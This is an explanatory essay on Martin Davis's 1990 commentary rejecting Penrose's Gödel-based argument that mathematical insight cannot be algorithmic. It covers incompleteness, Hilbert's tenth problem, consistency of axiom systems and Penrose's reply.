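# Martin Davis's 1990 commentary on Penrose, "Is Mathematical Insight Algorithmic?"

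## What was Penrose's argument that mathematical insight is not algorithmic?

"Is Mathematical Insight Algorithmic?" is a short commentary by the American logician Martin Davis (*Behavioral and Brain Sciences*, December 1990, pp. 659–660). It disputes an argument that Roger Penrose, a mathematical physicist at Oxford, made in his book *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989). Penrose held that Gödel's incompleteness theorem gives strong grounds for thinking that human mathematical insight cannot be the work of an algorithm, a step-by-step procedure of the kind a computer carries out. Davis replied that the theorem does not settle the question.

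The journal prints a long article with short responses from specialists in several fields and a reply by the author. Penrose (1990) summarized his book, and thirty-seven commentaries followed. In one of them, *Roger Penrose's The Emperor's New Mind*, the computer scientist Jon Doyle (1990) finds two arguments in the book, one from observation, about how mathematicians come to see truths, and one from physics. Apart from a closing remark on quantum mechanics, Davis wrote only about the argument concerning mathematicians.

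Davis (1928–2023) was well placed to do so, having studied under Emil Post and Alonzo Church, two founders of the theory of what algorithms can and cannot do. In *Martin Davis* (2025), De Mol, Matiyasevich and colleagues count his textbook *Computability and Unsolvability* (1958) among the founding texts of computer science. Calvert, Harizanov and colleagues (*In Memory of Martin Davis*) credit him and three others with solving Hilbert's tenth problem by showing that no algorithm can tell, for every polynomial equation with integer coefficients, whether it has a solution in integers.

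Penrose used his conclusion to argue against strong AI, the view that carrying out a suitable algorithm is enough to have a mind. He also reasoned that if conscious thought is not algorithmic and brains are physical objects, then something in the brain must obey laws that no computer can simulate. He looked for those laws in the gap between quantum and classical physics.

### Algorithms and formal systems

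Penrose and Davis both use "algorithm" to mean any procedure that a Turing machine could carry out. A Turing machine is an idealised device, described by Alan Turing in the 1930s, with a finite list of instructions and a tape of unlimited length. It reads and changes the marks on the tape one at a time. This simple device can do whatever an ordinary computer can. For example, testing whether 91 is prime by trying 2, 3, 4 and so on as divisors is an algorithm, and it stops at 7 because 7 divides 91.

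Penrose calls a system algorithmic if a general-purpose computer could simulate it. This includes rigid recipes, but also neural networks, parallel computers and programs that learn from experience, since their learning rules are themselves algorithms. In his view, random choices make no useful difference, because a computer can imitate them with pseudo-random numbers.

A formal system is a set of axioms and rules of proof stated so exactly that an algorithm can check any proof. The usual example is Peano arithmetic, the standard elementary axioms for the natural numbers. If S means "the next number after", then 1 is S0 and 2 is SS0. Two of the axioms are x + 0 = x and x + Sy = S(x + y). These give S0 + S0 = S(S0 + 0) = SS0, which proves that 1 + 1 = 2. A computer can check each step just by comparing patterns of symbols. Peano arithmetic also has axioms of induction, by which every number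 has a property if 0 has it and the next number after any number with the property has it too.

Three virtues of a formal system matter in this dispute:

- A system is *consistent* if it never proves both a statement and its negation. In standard logic every statement follows from a contradiction, so an inconsistent system proves everything, 2 = 3 included.
- It is *sound* if all its theorems are true in their intended meaning. A sound system must be consistent, but a consistent one need not be sound.
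- It is *ω-consistent* ("omega-consistent") if it never proves that 0 has some property, that 1 has it, that 2 has it and so on for every number, while also proving that some number lacks it. This is a stronger demand than consistency.

A system can be consistent without being sound. One example is Peano arithmetic with a new symbol, c, and the added axioms "c is not 0", "c is not 1", "c is not 2" and so on without end. Any single proof uses only finitely many of these axioms, and we can make all of those true by letting c stand for a large enough number. So, given that the axioms of Peano arithmetic are true, no proof reaches a contradiction, and the enlarged system is consistent. It is not sound, because c would have to be a natural number that differs from every natural number. It is also not ω-consistent, because it proves that each of 0, 1, 2 and so on differs from c, and also proves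 that some number, namely c itself, does not.

### Gödel's two theorems

Kurt Gödel published his incompleteness theorems in 1931. The first, as given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorems*, is that any consistent formal system F that can carry out a certain amount of elementary arithmetic has statements in its language that F can neither prove nor disprove.

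Seven axioms about addition, multiplication and the next number supply enough arithmetic, even without induction. But the condition does exclude some systems. The theory of addition alone, for example, is complete, and an algorithm can decide every question in it.

Gödel's proof produces a particular undecided statement for each F. He gave a code number to every formula and to every finite sequence of formulas, so that each proof in F also has a number. Because an algorithm can check proofs, the question whether the number x codes a proof of the formula numbered y becomes a question of arithmetic, and calculation settles it for any given x and y. Gödel then showed how to construct a sentence, here written G(F), for which F itself proves the following equivalence:

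G(F) holds if and only if no number codes a proof of G(F) in F.

Suppose that F proved G(F). Some number n would code that proof, and this fact would be provable in F by calculation. F would therefore prove that some number codes a proof of G(F), which by the equivalence gives the negation of G(F), so F would be inconsistent. So if F is consistent, no number codes a proof of G(F), which is the condition under which G(F) is true. The Gödel sentence of a consistent system is therefore true but unprovable in that system.

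Gödel needed the stronger assumption of ω-consistency to show that F cannot prove the negation of G(F) either. In 1936, J. Barkley Rosser constructed a slightly different sentence that F can neither prove nor disprove, assuming only that F is consistent. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, one can find the undecided sentence mechanically from a specification of F.

Adding G(F) to F as a new axiom produces another formal system with its own Gödel sentence, so the enlarged system is still incomplete. The same holds for ZFC, the axioms of set theory that suffice for nearly all ordinary mathematics.

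The second theorem is that a consistent system with slightly more arithmetic than the first theorem requires cannot prove its own consistency. Such a system F can reproduce the reasoning just given, and so can prove "if F is consistent, then G(F)". If F could also prove its own consistency, it would prove G(F), which the first theorem rules out. The second theorem doesn't rule out establishing F's consistency convincingly by other means, which is possible for many systems.

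Penrose's summary also describes a simpler result related to the first theorem, due in essence to Turing, that follows the same pattern. Suppose H is an algorithm that examines computations and reports whether they stop or run for ever. H may sometimes give no answer, but it never gives a wrong one. Let K be a program that takes the text of any program, uses H to check whether that program stops when run on its own text, and then does the opposite of what H reports. If H gives no answer, K keeps running. Now suppose K is run on its own text. If H reported that this computation stops, it would run for ever, and if H reported that it runs for ever, it would stop. Since H is never wrong, it must give no answer, so K runs for ever. Anyone who knows that H is reliable therefore knows that this computation never stops, which H cannot determine. Penrose takes this to show that a person can in principle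 use insight to "outdo" any given algorithm of this type.

### Lucas's argument of 1961

Before Penrose, the Oxford philosopher J. R. Lucas (1961) used Gödel's work to argue in *Minds, Machines and Goedel* that no machine is an adequate model of the mind. He reasoned that a machine has a definite number of types of operation and built-in assumptions, which can be written down as the rules and axioms of a formal system. Any truths of arithmetic the machine can produce are theorems of that system. If the system is consistent, the machine cannot produce the system's Gödel sentence, but a human who follows Gödel's reasoning can see that the sentence is true.

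Lucas described the dispute as a game in which his opponent, the mechanist, first names a definite machine, and Lucas answers with its Gödel sentence. The mechanist may add that sentence to the machine, but the result is a different machine with a different Gödel sentence. Installing a device that adds Gödel sentences endlessly does not help, because the device must follow some finite rule, so the machine containing it corresponds to another formal system with its own Gödel sentence.

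Lucas knew that the argument depends on consistency, and he conceded that there is "no absolute proof" of it. He answered that human inconsistencies are mistakes, not settled policy. People give up one half of a contradiction when they notice it, whereas an inconsistent machine would assert anything. He thought a mind could reasonably assert its own consistency on such informal grounds.

A more important difficulty for Penrose was that constructing the Gödel sentence of one's own mind requires knowing which formal system the mind embodies. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel’s Theorem* credits this point to Paul Benacerraf, who raised it in 1967. The human algorithm might be so complex that nobody could write down its Gödel sentence. Gödel's theorem therefore shows only that either no formal system captures human arithmetical ability, or one does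 but humans cannot comprehend its specification.

### Penrose's version

Penrose accepted that Lucas's reasoning was incomplete for this reason. He wrote that a mathematician who is running some algorithm cannot know what it is, "let alone be convinced of its validity". In his own argument, he assumes that mathematicians do judge truth by algorithm and tries to show that this leads to absurdity. He summarized the argument as follows.

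1. Every sufficiently broad formal system F has a Gödel sentence G(F). This is a definite statement about numbers, of the form "every natural number has such and such a property", where an algorithm can check the property for any given number. The rules of F do not suffice to derive it.
2. Anyone who believes that the axioms and rules of F are valid ways of reaching mathematical truth must believe that G(F) is true as well. In his reply to the commentators Penrose named this step the "Gödelian insight".
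3. Formal systems and algorithms are equivalent for the purpose of establishing mathematical truths. For every formal system there is an algorithm that generates all its theorems, and for every algorithm that generates mathematical statements there is a formal system that contains those statements. A mathematician who judges truth by an algorithm is therefore using, in effect, a formal system.
4. Mathematicians can communicate their arguments. An argument that is free of error and convinces one of them will convince another who has fully grasped it, and this includes the step from F to G(F). If mathematicians use algorithms at all, then their various algorithms must be equivalent to one universal system that they all share.
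5. Mathematicians can never know that this universal system is the one they use. If they knew it, they would construct its Gödel sentence and know that to be true, although the system cannot derive it. The shared algorithm must accordingly be so complicated or obscure that they can never know it to be valid.
6. This contradicts what mathematics is. Mathematicians do not defer to obscure rules that they can never hope to understand; they require that each step of a proof be reducible, at least in principle, to something simple and obvious. So they do not ascertain mathematical truth merely by using an algorithm.

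Penrose repairs Lucas's argument by appealing to the whole mathematical community. When the argument is about a single mind, the reply that its algorithm is unknowable has some force. Gödel's theorem does not rule out that a person's brain might follow a very intricate procedure, unique to that person and unknown to everyone. Penrose grants that this is "rather more believable" of an individual than of mathematicians as a body. Mathematicians share what they can explain to one another, and a proof becomes common property only when others have followed it step by step. An algorithm behind that shared practice would have to stay incomprehensible to people whose work is to make each step comprehensible. Penrose found this implausible and went on to defend that view in his reply.

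Penrose called his argument as blatant a reduction to absurdity as one could hope for, "short of an actual mathematical proof". The unprovable sentence comes from Gödel's theorem, but the claims that mathematicians share one standard of truth and could not be relying on rules beyond their understanding come from his view of how mathematics works.

Penrose then extended his argument to consciousness. To be convinced by a mathematical argument, one must "see" that it is true, and Penrose regarded this seeing as the essence of being conscious. He thought the same non-algorithmic ingredient was present in all conscious thinking, including that of at least some animals, and he chose mathematics because he could make the point most precisely there.

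## Why did Davis think the argument fails?

In *Is Mathematical Insight Algorithmic?*, Davis called Penrose's argument "seemingly persuasive" but "deeply flawed". He thought a closer look at what Gödel proved reveals the flaw. An algorithm can produce the Gödel sentence of any set of axioms, and people have no reason to believe that sentence unless they have reason to believe the axioms are consistent. Earlier in the paper, Davis explained why mathematicians agree about proofs, because Penrose had emphasized that agreement.

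### Why mathematicians agree about proofs

Davis starts from first-order logic, the formal system that covers "and", "or", "not", "implies", "all" and "there exists". In principle, mathematicians can write all their reasoning in it. The axioms are the premises, and a theorem is a formula that follows from them. There are two ways to define "follows".

On the *semantic* definition, a formula follows from some premises if it is true under every interpretation that makes the premises true. An interpretation fixes which objects the formulas are about and what the non-logical symbols mean. For example, "some object is the greatest" does not follow from the premise "if x < y and y < z, then x < z". Both statements are true if the objects are just 1, 2 and 3, but only the premise is true if the objects are all the natural numbers.

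On the *syntactic* definition, a formula follows from the premises if one can derive it from them in a finite number of steps, using fixed rules for manipulating symbols. For example, one rule allows deriving "B" from "A" and "A implies B".

The semantic definition covers infinitely many interpretations, so nobody could check them all. Yet Gödel's completeness theorem, which he proved in his 1929 doctoral dissertation, shows that the two definitions always agree. The theorem answered a question that David Hilbert and Wilhelm Ackermann had stated precisely in print a year earlier, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kurt Gödel* (2007).

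It was harder to show that the rules can prove every valid formula. Gödel did this by proving that every formula is either refutable by the rules or true under some interpretation. Consider a formula such as "for every x there is a y with R(x, y)", where R is a condition that doesn't itself contain "all" or "there exists". Gödel examined longer and longer finite pieces of it: R(x₀, x₁), then R(x₀, x₁) together with R(x₁, x₂), and so on. If some piece can't be true under any interpretation, the rules refute both that piece and the original formula. If every piece can be true, the ways of making them true form an infinite tree with finitely many branches at each point. Such a tree has an endless path, which describes an interpretation that makes the whole formula true.

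The completeness theorem is compatible with the incompleteness theorem because the rules of logic suffice to derive everything that follows from the axioms, but some truths about numbers don't follow from the axioms. Together, the theorems imply that any consistent system F with enough arithmetic has an interpretation in which its axioms are true and G(F) is false. G(F) is true of the ordinary numbers, but such an interpretation also contains other objects, like c in the earlier example.

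Penrose had written that once people comprehend mathematical demonstrations, "their truth is clear and agreed by all". Davis saw no mystery in this agreement. If mathematicians accept the same axioms, and an algorithm can check whether a proof follows from them, they will agree about proofs.

Proof checking explains only part of how mathematicians work. They rarely write out fully formal proofs, so they also have to judge whether an informal argument could be made formal, and they have to find proofs as well as check them. A program that lists all proofs will eventually reach one for any formula that follows from the axioms, but if the formula does not follow, the program may search forever. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, Alonzo Church showed in 1936 that no algorithm can decide in every case whether a formula follows. Proof checking also does not explain why mathematicians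 accept the axioms, which the rest of Davis's commentary discusses.

### Incompleteness as a statement about equations

Davis gave the incompleteness theorem an unusually concrete form. There is an algorithm that takes any consistent set of axioms, provided the set is finite or specified by an algorithm, and outputs a polynomial equation, P = 0. The equation has no integer solutions, but nobody can deduce this from the axioms.

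A solution is a choice of integers that makes the equation true. For example, x² − 4 = 0 has the solutions 2 and −2, as substitution confirms. But x² − 2 = 0 has no integer solution, because 1² is too small, 2² is too large, and negative integers have the same squares. This short argument rules out every integer, but there may be no such argument for an equation with many unknowns. A program that tries every combination of integers in turn will find a solution if one exists. If none exists, the program never stops, and its failure so far doesn't show that there is no solution.

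Gödel's own sentence was about code numbers of proofs. Davis could replace it with an equation because of the work on Hilbert's tenth problem, to which he had himself contributed. The key notion is that of a *listable* set, a set of numbers whose members some program can print out one by one, perhaps without end. The composite numbers (4, 6, 8, 9 and so on) are an example. They also have a description by an equation: a number a is composite exactly if

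a − (x + 2)(y + 2) = 0

has a solution in natural numbers x and y. For a = 6 there is the solution x = 0, y = 1, while for a = 7 there is none. Around 1950 Davis conjectured that every listable set has a description of this kind.

De Mol and colleagues trace the proof back to Davis's dissertation, where he described every listable set by a polynomial equation, except that one condition of the form "for every y up to z" remained. In 1961 Davis, Hilary Putnam and Julia Robinson removed that condition, but they had to let unknowns appear as exponents, as in 2ˣ. In 1970 Yuri Matiyasevich completed the proof by showing that ordinary polynomial equations can express exponentiation. Calvert and colleagues point out that restricting the solutions to natural numbers makes no real difference, because every natural number is a sum of four integer squares, so one can replace each unknown with such a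 sum.

So any question about whether a program stops is equivalent to a question about whether an equation has a solution. *Undecidable problems in quantum field theory* (2022) states that for any Turing machine, one can construct a polynomial equation that has a solution if and only if the machine halts.

Davis also credited Rosser, who had removed the need to assume ω-consistency. Rosser's sentence states, in effect, that for any proof of it there is a proof of its negation with a smaller code number. Davis didn't strictly need this improvement, because he claimed only that the axioms cannot prove the absence of solutions, and consistency was already enough for that.

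### A worked example

Davis did not explain how his algorithm finds the equation. The following is a standard reconstruction.

1. Start with a set of axioms, A. Write a program that goes through all finite strings of symbols, shortest first, and checks whether each one is a proof from A. The program stops if it finds a proof of a contradiction, such as 0 = 1.
2. This program stops exactly if A is inconsistent.
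3. Translate the program into a polynomial equation P = 0 that has an integer solution exactly if the program stops.
4. The statement "P = 0 has no integer solutions" is therefore true exactly if A is consistent.

Suppose A is Peano arithmetic. Given that its axioms are consistent, the program runs forever and the equation has no solutions. But Peano arithmetic cannot prove this. It can prove that the translation in steps 2 to 4 is correct, so if it could prove that the equation has no solutions, it could also prove its own consistency, which Gödel's second theorem rules out.

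Adding the axiom S0 = 0, which says that the next number after 0 is 0 itself, makes Peano arithmetic inconsistent, because it already has an axiom that 0 does not come after any number. The program finds the contradiction and stops. The corresponding equation therefore has a solution, made up of integers that encode the program's run, so the statement that it has no solution is false. The inconsistent axioms still prove that statement, because they prove every statement.

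The same recipe outputs an equation whether or not the axioms are consistent, so someone who trusted every sentence it produced would end up believing falsehoods.

Carl and Moroz (2012), in *On a diophantine representation of the predicate of provability*, carried out such a construction for set theory. Like Gödel, they numbered the formulas. If t is the first variable in their list, "t is a member of t" has the number 1 and its negation has the number 2. With p(x, y) = (x + y − 2)(x + y − 1)/2 + y, the formula "A implies B" has the number 4p(a, b), where a and b are the numbers of A and B. One group of logical axioms has the form "A implies (B implies A)". A number u therefore belongs to an axiom of this group exactly if the equation

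u = 4p(a, 4p(b, a))

has a solution in positive integers a and b. If both A and B are formula 1, then "B implies A" is formula 4 and the whole axiom is formula 40.

Other equations express the remaining axioms and the rules of proof. One can merge several equations into one by adding squares, because a sum of squares is zero only if each term is zero. Carl and Moroz's final polynomial has more than a million terms, and nobody could tell by looking at it whether it has a solution.

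### Where insight would have to come in

An algorithm can write down the Gödel sentence, so that step requires no insight. Neither does proving the statement "if the axioms are consistent, then P = 0 has no solutions", which is an ordinary theorem that a computer can derive. Davis wrote that if insight plays any part, it must be in "convincing oneself that the given axioms are indeed consistent".

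Penrose compared a formal system F, which cannot prove G(F), with a person who sees that G(F) is true. But the person has used an extra premise, that F is consistent. A computer given that premise can draw the same conclusion, and without it, a person is no better placed than a computer. Penrose spoke of believing that a system's axioms and rules are valid, but Davis's argument requires only that the system be consistent. That is enough for the equation to have no solutions, even if some of the axioms are false.

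Penrose could still argue that people judge consistency in a way no algorithm can match. Davis called the matter "quite murky" and named five great logicians who had proposed serious systems of logic that turned out to be inconsistent: Gottlob Frege, Haskell Curry, Alonzo Church, W. V. Quine and Rosser.

Davis gave no details, but the history of most examples on the list is well known. In 1893 Frege published the first volume of a work meant to derive arithmetic from logic. In 1902 Bertrand Russell found a contradiction in the system. Frege's system included the class of all classes that are not members of themselves, and this class is a member of itself exactly if it is not.

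Church knew of Russell's paradox and tried to avoid it. According to Seldin's *The Logic of Curry and Church* (2008), Church published a new system in 1932 that restricted the law of excluded middle, the principle that either a statement or its negation holds. He soon discovered that his axioms were contradictory and published a repaired version in 1933. Late in 1934, his students Stephen Kleene and Rosser showed that the system was still inconsistent by deriving a version of Richard's paradox, which arises from listing everything definable and then using the list to define something not on it.

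Church learned of Gödel's theorems in 1931 and thought his system might be different enough to escape the second one. Kleene (1981) remarked in *Origins of Recursive Function Theory* that Church was right, because the system is inconsistent and so proves everything, including its own consistency.

Curry had been developing his own system, combinatory logic, since the late 1920s. Like Church, he wanted to base mathematics on functions instead of sets. The proof that Kleene and Rosser published in 1935 applied to his system too, and Curry later gave a much simpler derivation in *The inconsistency of certain formal logics*. Parts of both systems survived. Church, Kleene and Rosser extracted the lambda calculus, a theory of functions, from Church's logic, and Church used it in 1936 to prove that some mathematical problems have no algorithmic solution. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's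 *Haskell Brooks Curry (1900-1982)* describes the consistent core of Curry's system as "a kind of prototype" of functional programming languages.

Quine's case followed a similar course. He published a system in 1940, and Rosser derived a contradiction from it in 1942.

These cases support Davis's remark that "insight" did not help. Expertise did not guarantee consistency, even for people who knew the earlier paradoxes and were trying to avoid them. But Church had thought in 1933 that his system might be inconsistent, so he is not an example of someone who was sure and wrong. Also, Penrose relied on the shared judgement of the wider mathematical community, which never adopted any of these systems. Davis's remarks about axioms in current use are more relevant to that judgement.

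### Degrees of confidence

Davis said that new axioms are just as problematic as new theories in physics, and that people come to accept them on similar grounds. He then went through several sets of axioms and asked how confident one can be that the equation corresponding to each has no solutions.

Davis thought confidence was justified for Peano arithmetic, because mathematicians can prove its consistency by unproblematic methods. Gödel's second theorem implies that those methods must go beyond Peano arithmetic. The best-known proof, by Gerhard Gentzen (1936), uses a form of induction that extends past the natural numbers into the infinite ordinals, which continue the counting sequence after all the finite numbers. Gentzen assigned an ordinal to each proof and showed how to turn any proof of a contradiction into another with a smaller ordinal. Repeating this would produce an endless decreasing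 sequence of ordinals, which is impossible, so there can be no proof of a contradiction. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, limited forms of this induction are acceptable even to constructivists, who reject some standard methods of proof.

Davis was more cautious in a later essay, which De Mol and colleagues quote. He wrote that if someone showed him a proof that Peano arithmetic is inconsistent, he would be "very very skeptical" but would not say he knew the proof must be wrong.

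For ZFC, Davis expected most mathematicians to accept that the equation has no solutions, "but hardly on the basis of a sudden insight". Their confidence had grown slowly over almost a century. Mathematicians can prove that the equation has no solutions, but only by assuming more than ZFC. Carl and Moroz give the example of an inaccessible cardinal, an infinite number so large that ZFC cannot prove that it exists. Someone who doubted ZFC would have little reason to trust such an assumption.

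The last group consists of ZFC with further axioms. Some of these assert that very large infinite sets exist. Another, projective determinacy, is about infinite games in which two players take turns choosing whole numbers. It asserts that one player has a winning strategy whenever the winning sequences form a set of a certain definable kind. Davis thought that most experts would be very cautious about the corresponding equations. In the late 1980s, Donald Martin, John Steel and Hugh Woodin had shown that projective determinacy follows from suitable axioms about large infinite sets. Confidence in those axioms therefore justifies confidence in projective determinacy, but the axioms themselves still need some other support. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls such axioms more controversial than ZFC but adds that many set theorists find them plausible.

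All these equations are constructed by the same method, and the step from consistency to the absence of solutions is equally certain in each case. Confidence that an equation has no solutions therefore varies only with confidence in the axioms. Penrose claims that mathematicians require each step to be reducible to something simple and obvious. But if Davis is right about ZFC, they rely on axioms whose consistency is not obvious, and they do so partly because long use has revealed no contradiction.

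### What Davis left open

None of this shows that human mathematical thinking is algorithmic, and Davis did not say that it does. People might weigh the evidence for axioms in a way that no computer could reproduce. Davis wrote that there is "certainly room for disagreement" about whether the processes by which people develop and accept theories are algorithmic, and that Gödel's theorem has "nothing decisive to contribute".

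Davis's view went further than this conclusion. De Mol and colleagues describe him as a mechanist convinced that human brains cannot surpass incompleteness. But when he later criticized proposals for machines more powerful than Turing's, he allowed that some new development might one day lead to a physical realization of an uncomputable quantity.

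## What did Penrose reply, and does the reply work?

Penrose answered the commentaries together in the same issue, under the title "The Nonalgorithmic Mind". He wrote that there was "actually nothing wrong" with his argument and blamed himself for not explaining it more clearly. He named Davis when answering several objections, usually along with other critics who had raised similar ones.

### The step from F to G(F)

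Davis had objected that nobody has reason to believe a Gödel sentence without reason to believe the axioms consistent. Penrose did not dispute this. He said his point had always been that the step from a formal system F to its Gödel sentence G(F) is valid, so anyone who accepts F as sound must also accept G(F) as true, not that people can see the truth of G(F) in a particular case. He considered this step, the Gödelian insight, as good as any other way of deriving new truths from old, and he held that the rules of F do not contain it. He treated how people know that F is sound as "part of what is assumed".

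But a formal system can carry out much of this step itself. In *Penrose's Gödelian Argument* (1995), a review of Penrose's second book on the subject, the logician Feferman explains that Peano arithmetic proves "if F is consistent, then G(F)" for any formal system F that includes Peano arithmetic. Gödel's argument that a consistent F cannot prove G(F) involves only numbers and calculations, so Peano arithmetic can reproduce it. Conversely, if F were inconsistent, it would prove every statement, including G(F), so G(F) would be false. G(F) is therefore equivalent to the statement that F is consistent, and Peano arithmetic proves this equivalence.

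Penrose was still right that F does not contain the whole step. His premise was that F is sound, which F cannot express, because a theorem of Alfred Tarski shows that a consistent system with enough arithmetic cannot define truth for its own statements. F can express its own consistency but cannot prove it, so a machine that prints only the theorems of F will print "if F is consistent, then G(F)" but never G(F) itself. The missing premise is that F is consistent, and Davis had said that any insight lies in seeing this.

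### Trust in the axioms

Penrose's best answer is that anyone who uses F already accepts this premise. Suppose a mathematician believes that some equation has no integer solutions because ZFC proves it. This belief makes sense only if ZFC does not prove false statements of this kind. Penrose pointed out that relying on the rules of F demands more trust than deriving G(F) does.

This answer can be made exact for the statements Penrose concentrated on, which have the form "every natural number has property Q", where an algorithm can check Q for any given number. Feferman credits David Hilbert with the observation that F is consistent if and only if all its theorems of this form are true. For example, suppose F proves that every number has Q, but 17 does not. F can also prove by calculation that 17 lacks Q, so F is inconsistent. Conversely, an inconsistent system proves every statement, including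 false ones of this form. Trusting F about such statements is therefore equivalent to believing that F is consistent, and so to believing G(F).

This weakens one use of Davis's examples, because uncertainty about axioms is no objection to the step from accepting F to accepting G(F). If experts are cautious about the equation for ZFC with very large infinite sets, they should be equally cautious about using those axioms to show that other equations have no solutions. Someone who thinks ZFC has a 95% chance of being sound should give its Gödel sentence at least a 95% chance of being true.

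Penrose also suggested avoiding disputes about enormous infinite sets by considering only statements about natural numbers. This doesn't remove the uncertainty, because Davis's equations are already about whole numbers, and whether the one for ZFC has a solution still depends on whether ZFC is consistent.

There is also a gap in Penrose's answer. A proof uses only finitely many axioms, so a person could accept theorems one at a time without ever judging the system as a whole. Łełyk and Nicolai (2023), in *Implicit Commitment in a General Setting*, study what else a person is committed to by accepting a system. They make two assumptions, which are roughly these:

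- If an efficient algorithm turns every proof in one system into a proof of the same statement in another, then accepting the second system brings all the commitments of the first.
- If weak arithmetic can show that A(0), A(1), A(2) and so on are all axioms of a system, then accepting the system brings a commitment to "A(x) for every x".

From these they derive a commitment to *uniform reflection*, which states, for each formula A, that for every x, if F proves A(x), then A(x) holds. For any particular numbers p and x, F can prove "if p codes a proof of A(x), then A(x)". If p codes such a proof, F proves A(x); otherwise, F proves by calculation that p does not code one. Adding all these statements to the axioms therefore yields no new theorems and, by the first assumption, no new commitments. The second assumption then gives the general statement. Applied to 0 = 1, it implies that F is consistent,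 and G(F) follows.

This supports Penrose's view that people who accept F should also accept G(F). But it doesn't show that they do so non-algorithmically, because an algorithm can write down the reflection statements for any given F and add them to F as new axioms.

### Consistency and ω-consistency

Penrose offered his critics a technical correction: his Gödel sentence depends on the ω-consistency of F, not just its consistency. He added that the difference was unimportant here. But consistency is enough to make G(F) true. Gödel needed ω-consistency only to show that F cannot prove the negation of G(F).

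For example, let F be Peano arithmetic with the added axiom "Peano arithmetic is inconsistent". If Peano arithmetic is consistent, so is F, because Peano arithmetic cannot refute the new axiom. G(F) is therefore true. But F proves that Peano arithmetic is inconsistent, so it also proves that F is inconsistent, and from this it proves the negation of G(F). F is consistent but not ω-consistent, because it proves of each particular number that the number does not code a proof of a contradiction in Peano arithmetic, but also proves that some number does.

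Feferman uses the same system to show that adding a true Gödel sentence can produce a contradiction. With G(F) added, F proves that F is consistent, and therefore that Peano arithmetic is consistent, which contradicts F's extra axiom. So F's consistency is enough to justify believing G(F), but not to make it safe to add G(F) to F and repeat the process. Soundness is enough for both, so Penrose's stronger premise does have a use.

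In his reply to reviewers of his second book, *Shadows of the Mind* (1994), Penrose (1996) admitted that he had "somehow (erroneously) picked up the belief" that Gödel's original sentence was equivalent to the ω-consistency of F. The sentence follows from ω-consistency but does not imply it. He agreed with Feferman that ω-consistency was a "red herring". His remark of 1990 may have come from the same misunderstanding. He said that the mistake affected none of his essential arguments, and Feferman also thought that correcting the logic would not affect Penrose's case.

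### Can a machine take the step?

Penrose listed Davis and Doyle among the critics who thought that a machine could carry out the whole Gödel procedure. He agreed that an algorithm can construct the unprovable sentence. In a note, he said it would not be hard to build an explicit Turing machine that takes any program for testing whether computations stop and finds a computation on which that program fails. But he denied that an algorithm can capture the insight that the procedure yields truths.

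His example starts with a system F, which we can assume for simplicity has finitely many axioms. He adds a rule that lets one derive, from any finite set of theorems, the Gödel sentence of the system that has those theorems as axioms and uses the rules of F. The enlarged system is F*.

F* can prove G₀, the Gödel sentence for the original axioms. It can then apply the new rule to those axioms together with G₀ to prove a second Gödel sentence, G₁, and continue in the same way to G₂, G₃ and so on. If F is sound, all these sentences are true, so F* is also sound. But F* is a formal system too, so it has a Gödel sentence, G(F*), which it cannot prove. Someone who understands why F* is sound can see that G(F*) is true. If a programmer automates that step too, the result is another system with another unprovable Gödel sentence. Penrose concluded that something always slips through "the algorithmic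 net".

Penrose was right that no single sound system can complete this process. But Davis had said only that an algorithm provides the Gödel sentence, and Penrose granted this. Doyle went further, arguing that computers can draw such conclusions as easily as they apply ordinary rules of deduction. The example doesn't show that people have an advantage over every machine, because another machine can prove G(F*), though not its own Gödel sentence. To do better, people would have to recognize the soundness of whatever algorithm describes their own reasoning, if there is one.

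### Adding consistency statements repeatedly

In 1939, Turing investigated how far this kind of extension can go. He started with a system T₀, such as Peano arithmetic, and added the statement that T₀ is consistent to get T₁. Adding the statement that T₁ is consistent gives T₂, and so on. T_ω combines all these finite stages, and adding the statement that T_ω is consistent gives T_(ω+1). The process can continue through further infinite ordinals.

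Stating that T_ω is consistent requires an algorithmic description of its axioms, and this description depends on how one represents the ordinals. Different representations of the same ordinal can lead to different theorems.

Turing proved that for any true statement of the form "every number has property Q", there is a representation of ω + 1 for which the resulting system proves it. Walsh (2021), in *On the hierarchy of natural theories*, explains that the truth of the statement is hidden in an unusual description of the original axioms, and that the repeated consistency statements play no part in the proof. Turing's result therefore does not show that people could discover any such truth by choosing the right representation.

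A simplified version of this trick uses Fermat's last theorem, which says that xⁿ + yⁿ = zⁿ has no solutions in positive integers if n is greater than 2. It describes a list of axioms as "the axioms of Peano arithmetic and, if Fermat's last theorem has a counterexample, 0 = 1". Since the theorem is true, the list contains only the axioms of Peano arithmetic. But the statement that the list is consistent immediately implies Fermat's last theorem, because a counterexample would put 0 = 1 on the list. In 1939 nobody could have known that this was a description of Peano arithmetic without knowing that Fermat's last theorem was true. Turing used the same theorem as an example and wrote that his result was "of no value" for establishing such truths.

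In 1962 Feferman proved a stronger result by repeatedly adding uniform reflection instead of consistency statements. Every true statement of arithmetic can be proved this way, given a suitable representation of some ordinal. Pakhomov, Rathjen and Rossegger (2024), in *Feferman's completeness theorem*, note that Feferman's proof also relies on artificial descriptions, which people can recognize as describing natural systems only if they already know that a certain sentence is true. No single representation works for all true statements. If one did, it would give a consistent formal system that proves every truth of the form "every number has property Q", which Gödel's theorem rules out.

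A machine can keep adding consistency or reflection statements along any representation it has, but no fixed procedure of this kind reaches every truth. Penrose said this in his second book, and Feferman agreed. But there is no evidence that people can find a suitable representation for every truth either. They prefer representations that seem natural, and Walsh says that nobody has a precise definition of "natural" here. People may have an ability that no algorithm can match, but they may instead have an algorithmic ability that they cannot yet define.

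### The equation and the "formalist" label

Penrose also objected that Davis's use of equations relies on insight, because someone has to know that the absence of solutions encodes the consistency of the axioms. He called the insights behind this "very ingenious ones" and said Davis was partly responsible for them. He added that people need non-algorithmic insight to tell sound procedures of this type from unsound ones.

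Finding the method took ingenuity, as twenty years passed between Davis's conjecture and Matiyasevich's final step. But the result was a theorem, and a computer can check a formal proof of it. Gödel's theorem concerns sentences that a system cannot prove, so it doesn't show that finding a proof of a provable theorem requires more than an algorithm. Penrose assumed that the insight was non-algorithmic, which is what he needed to show.

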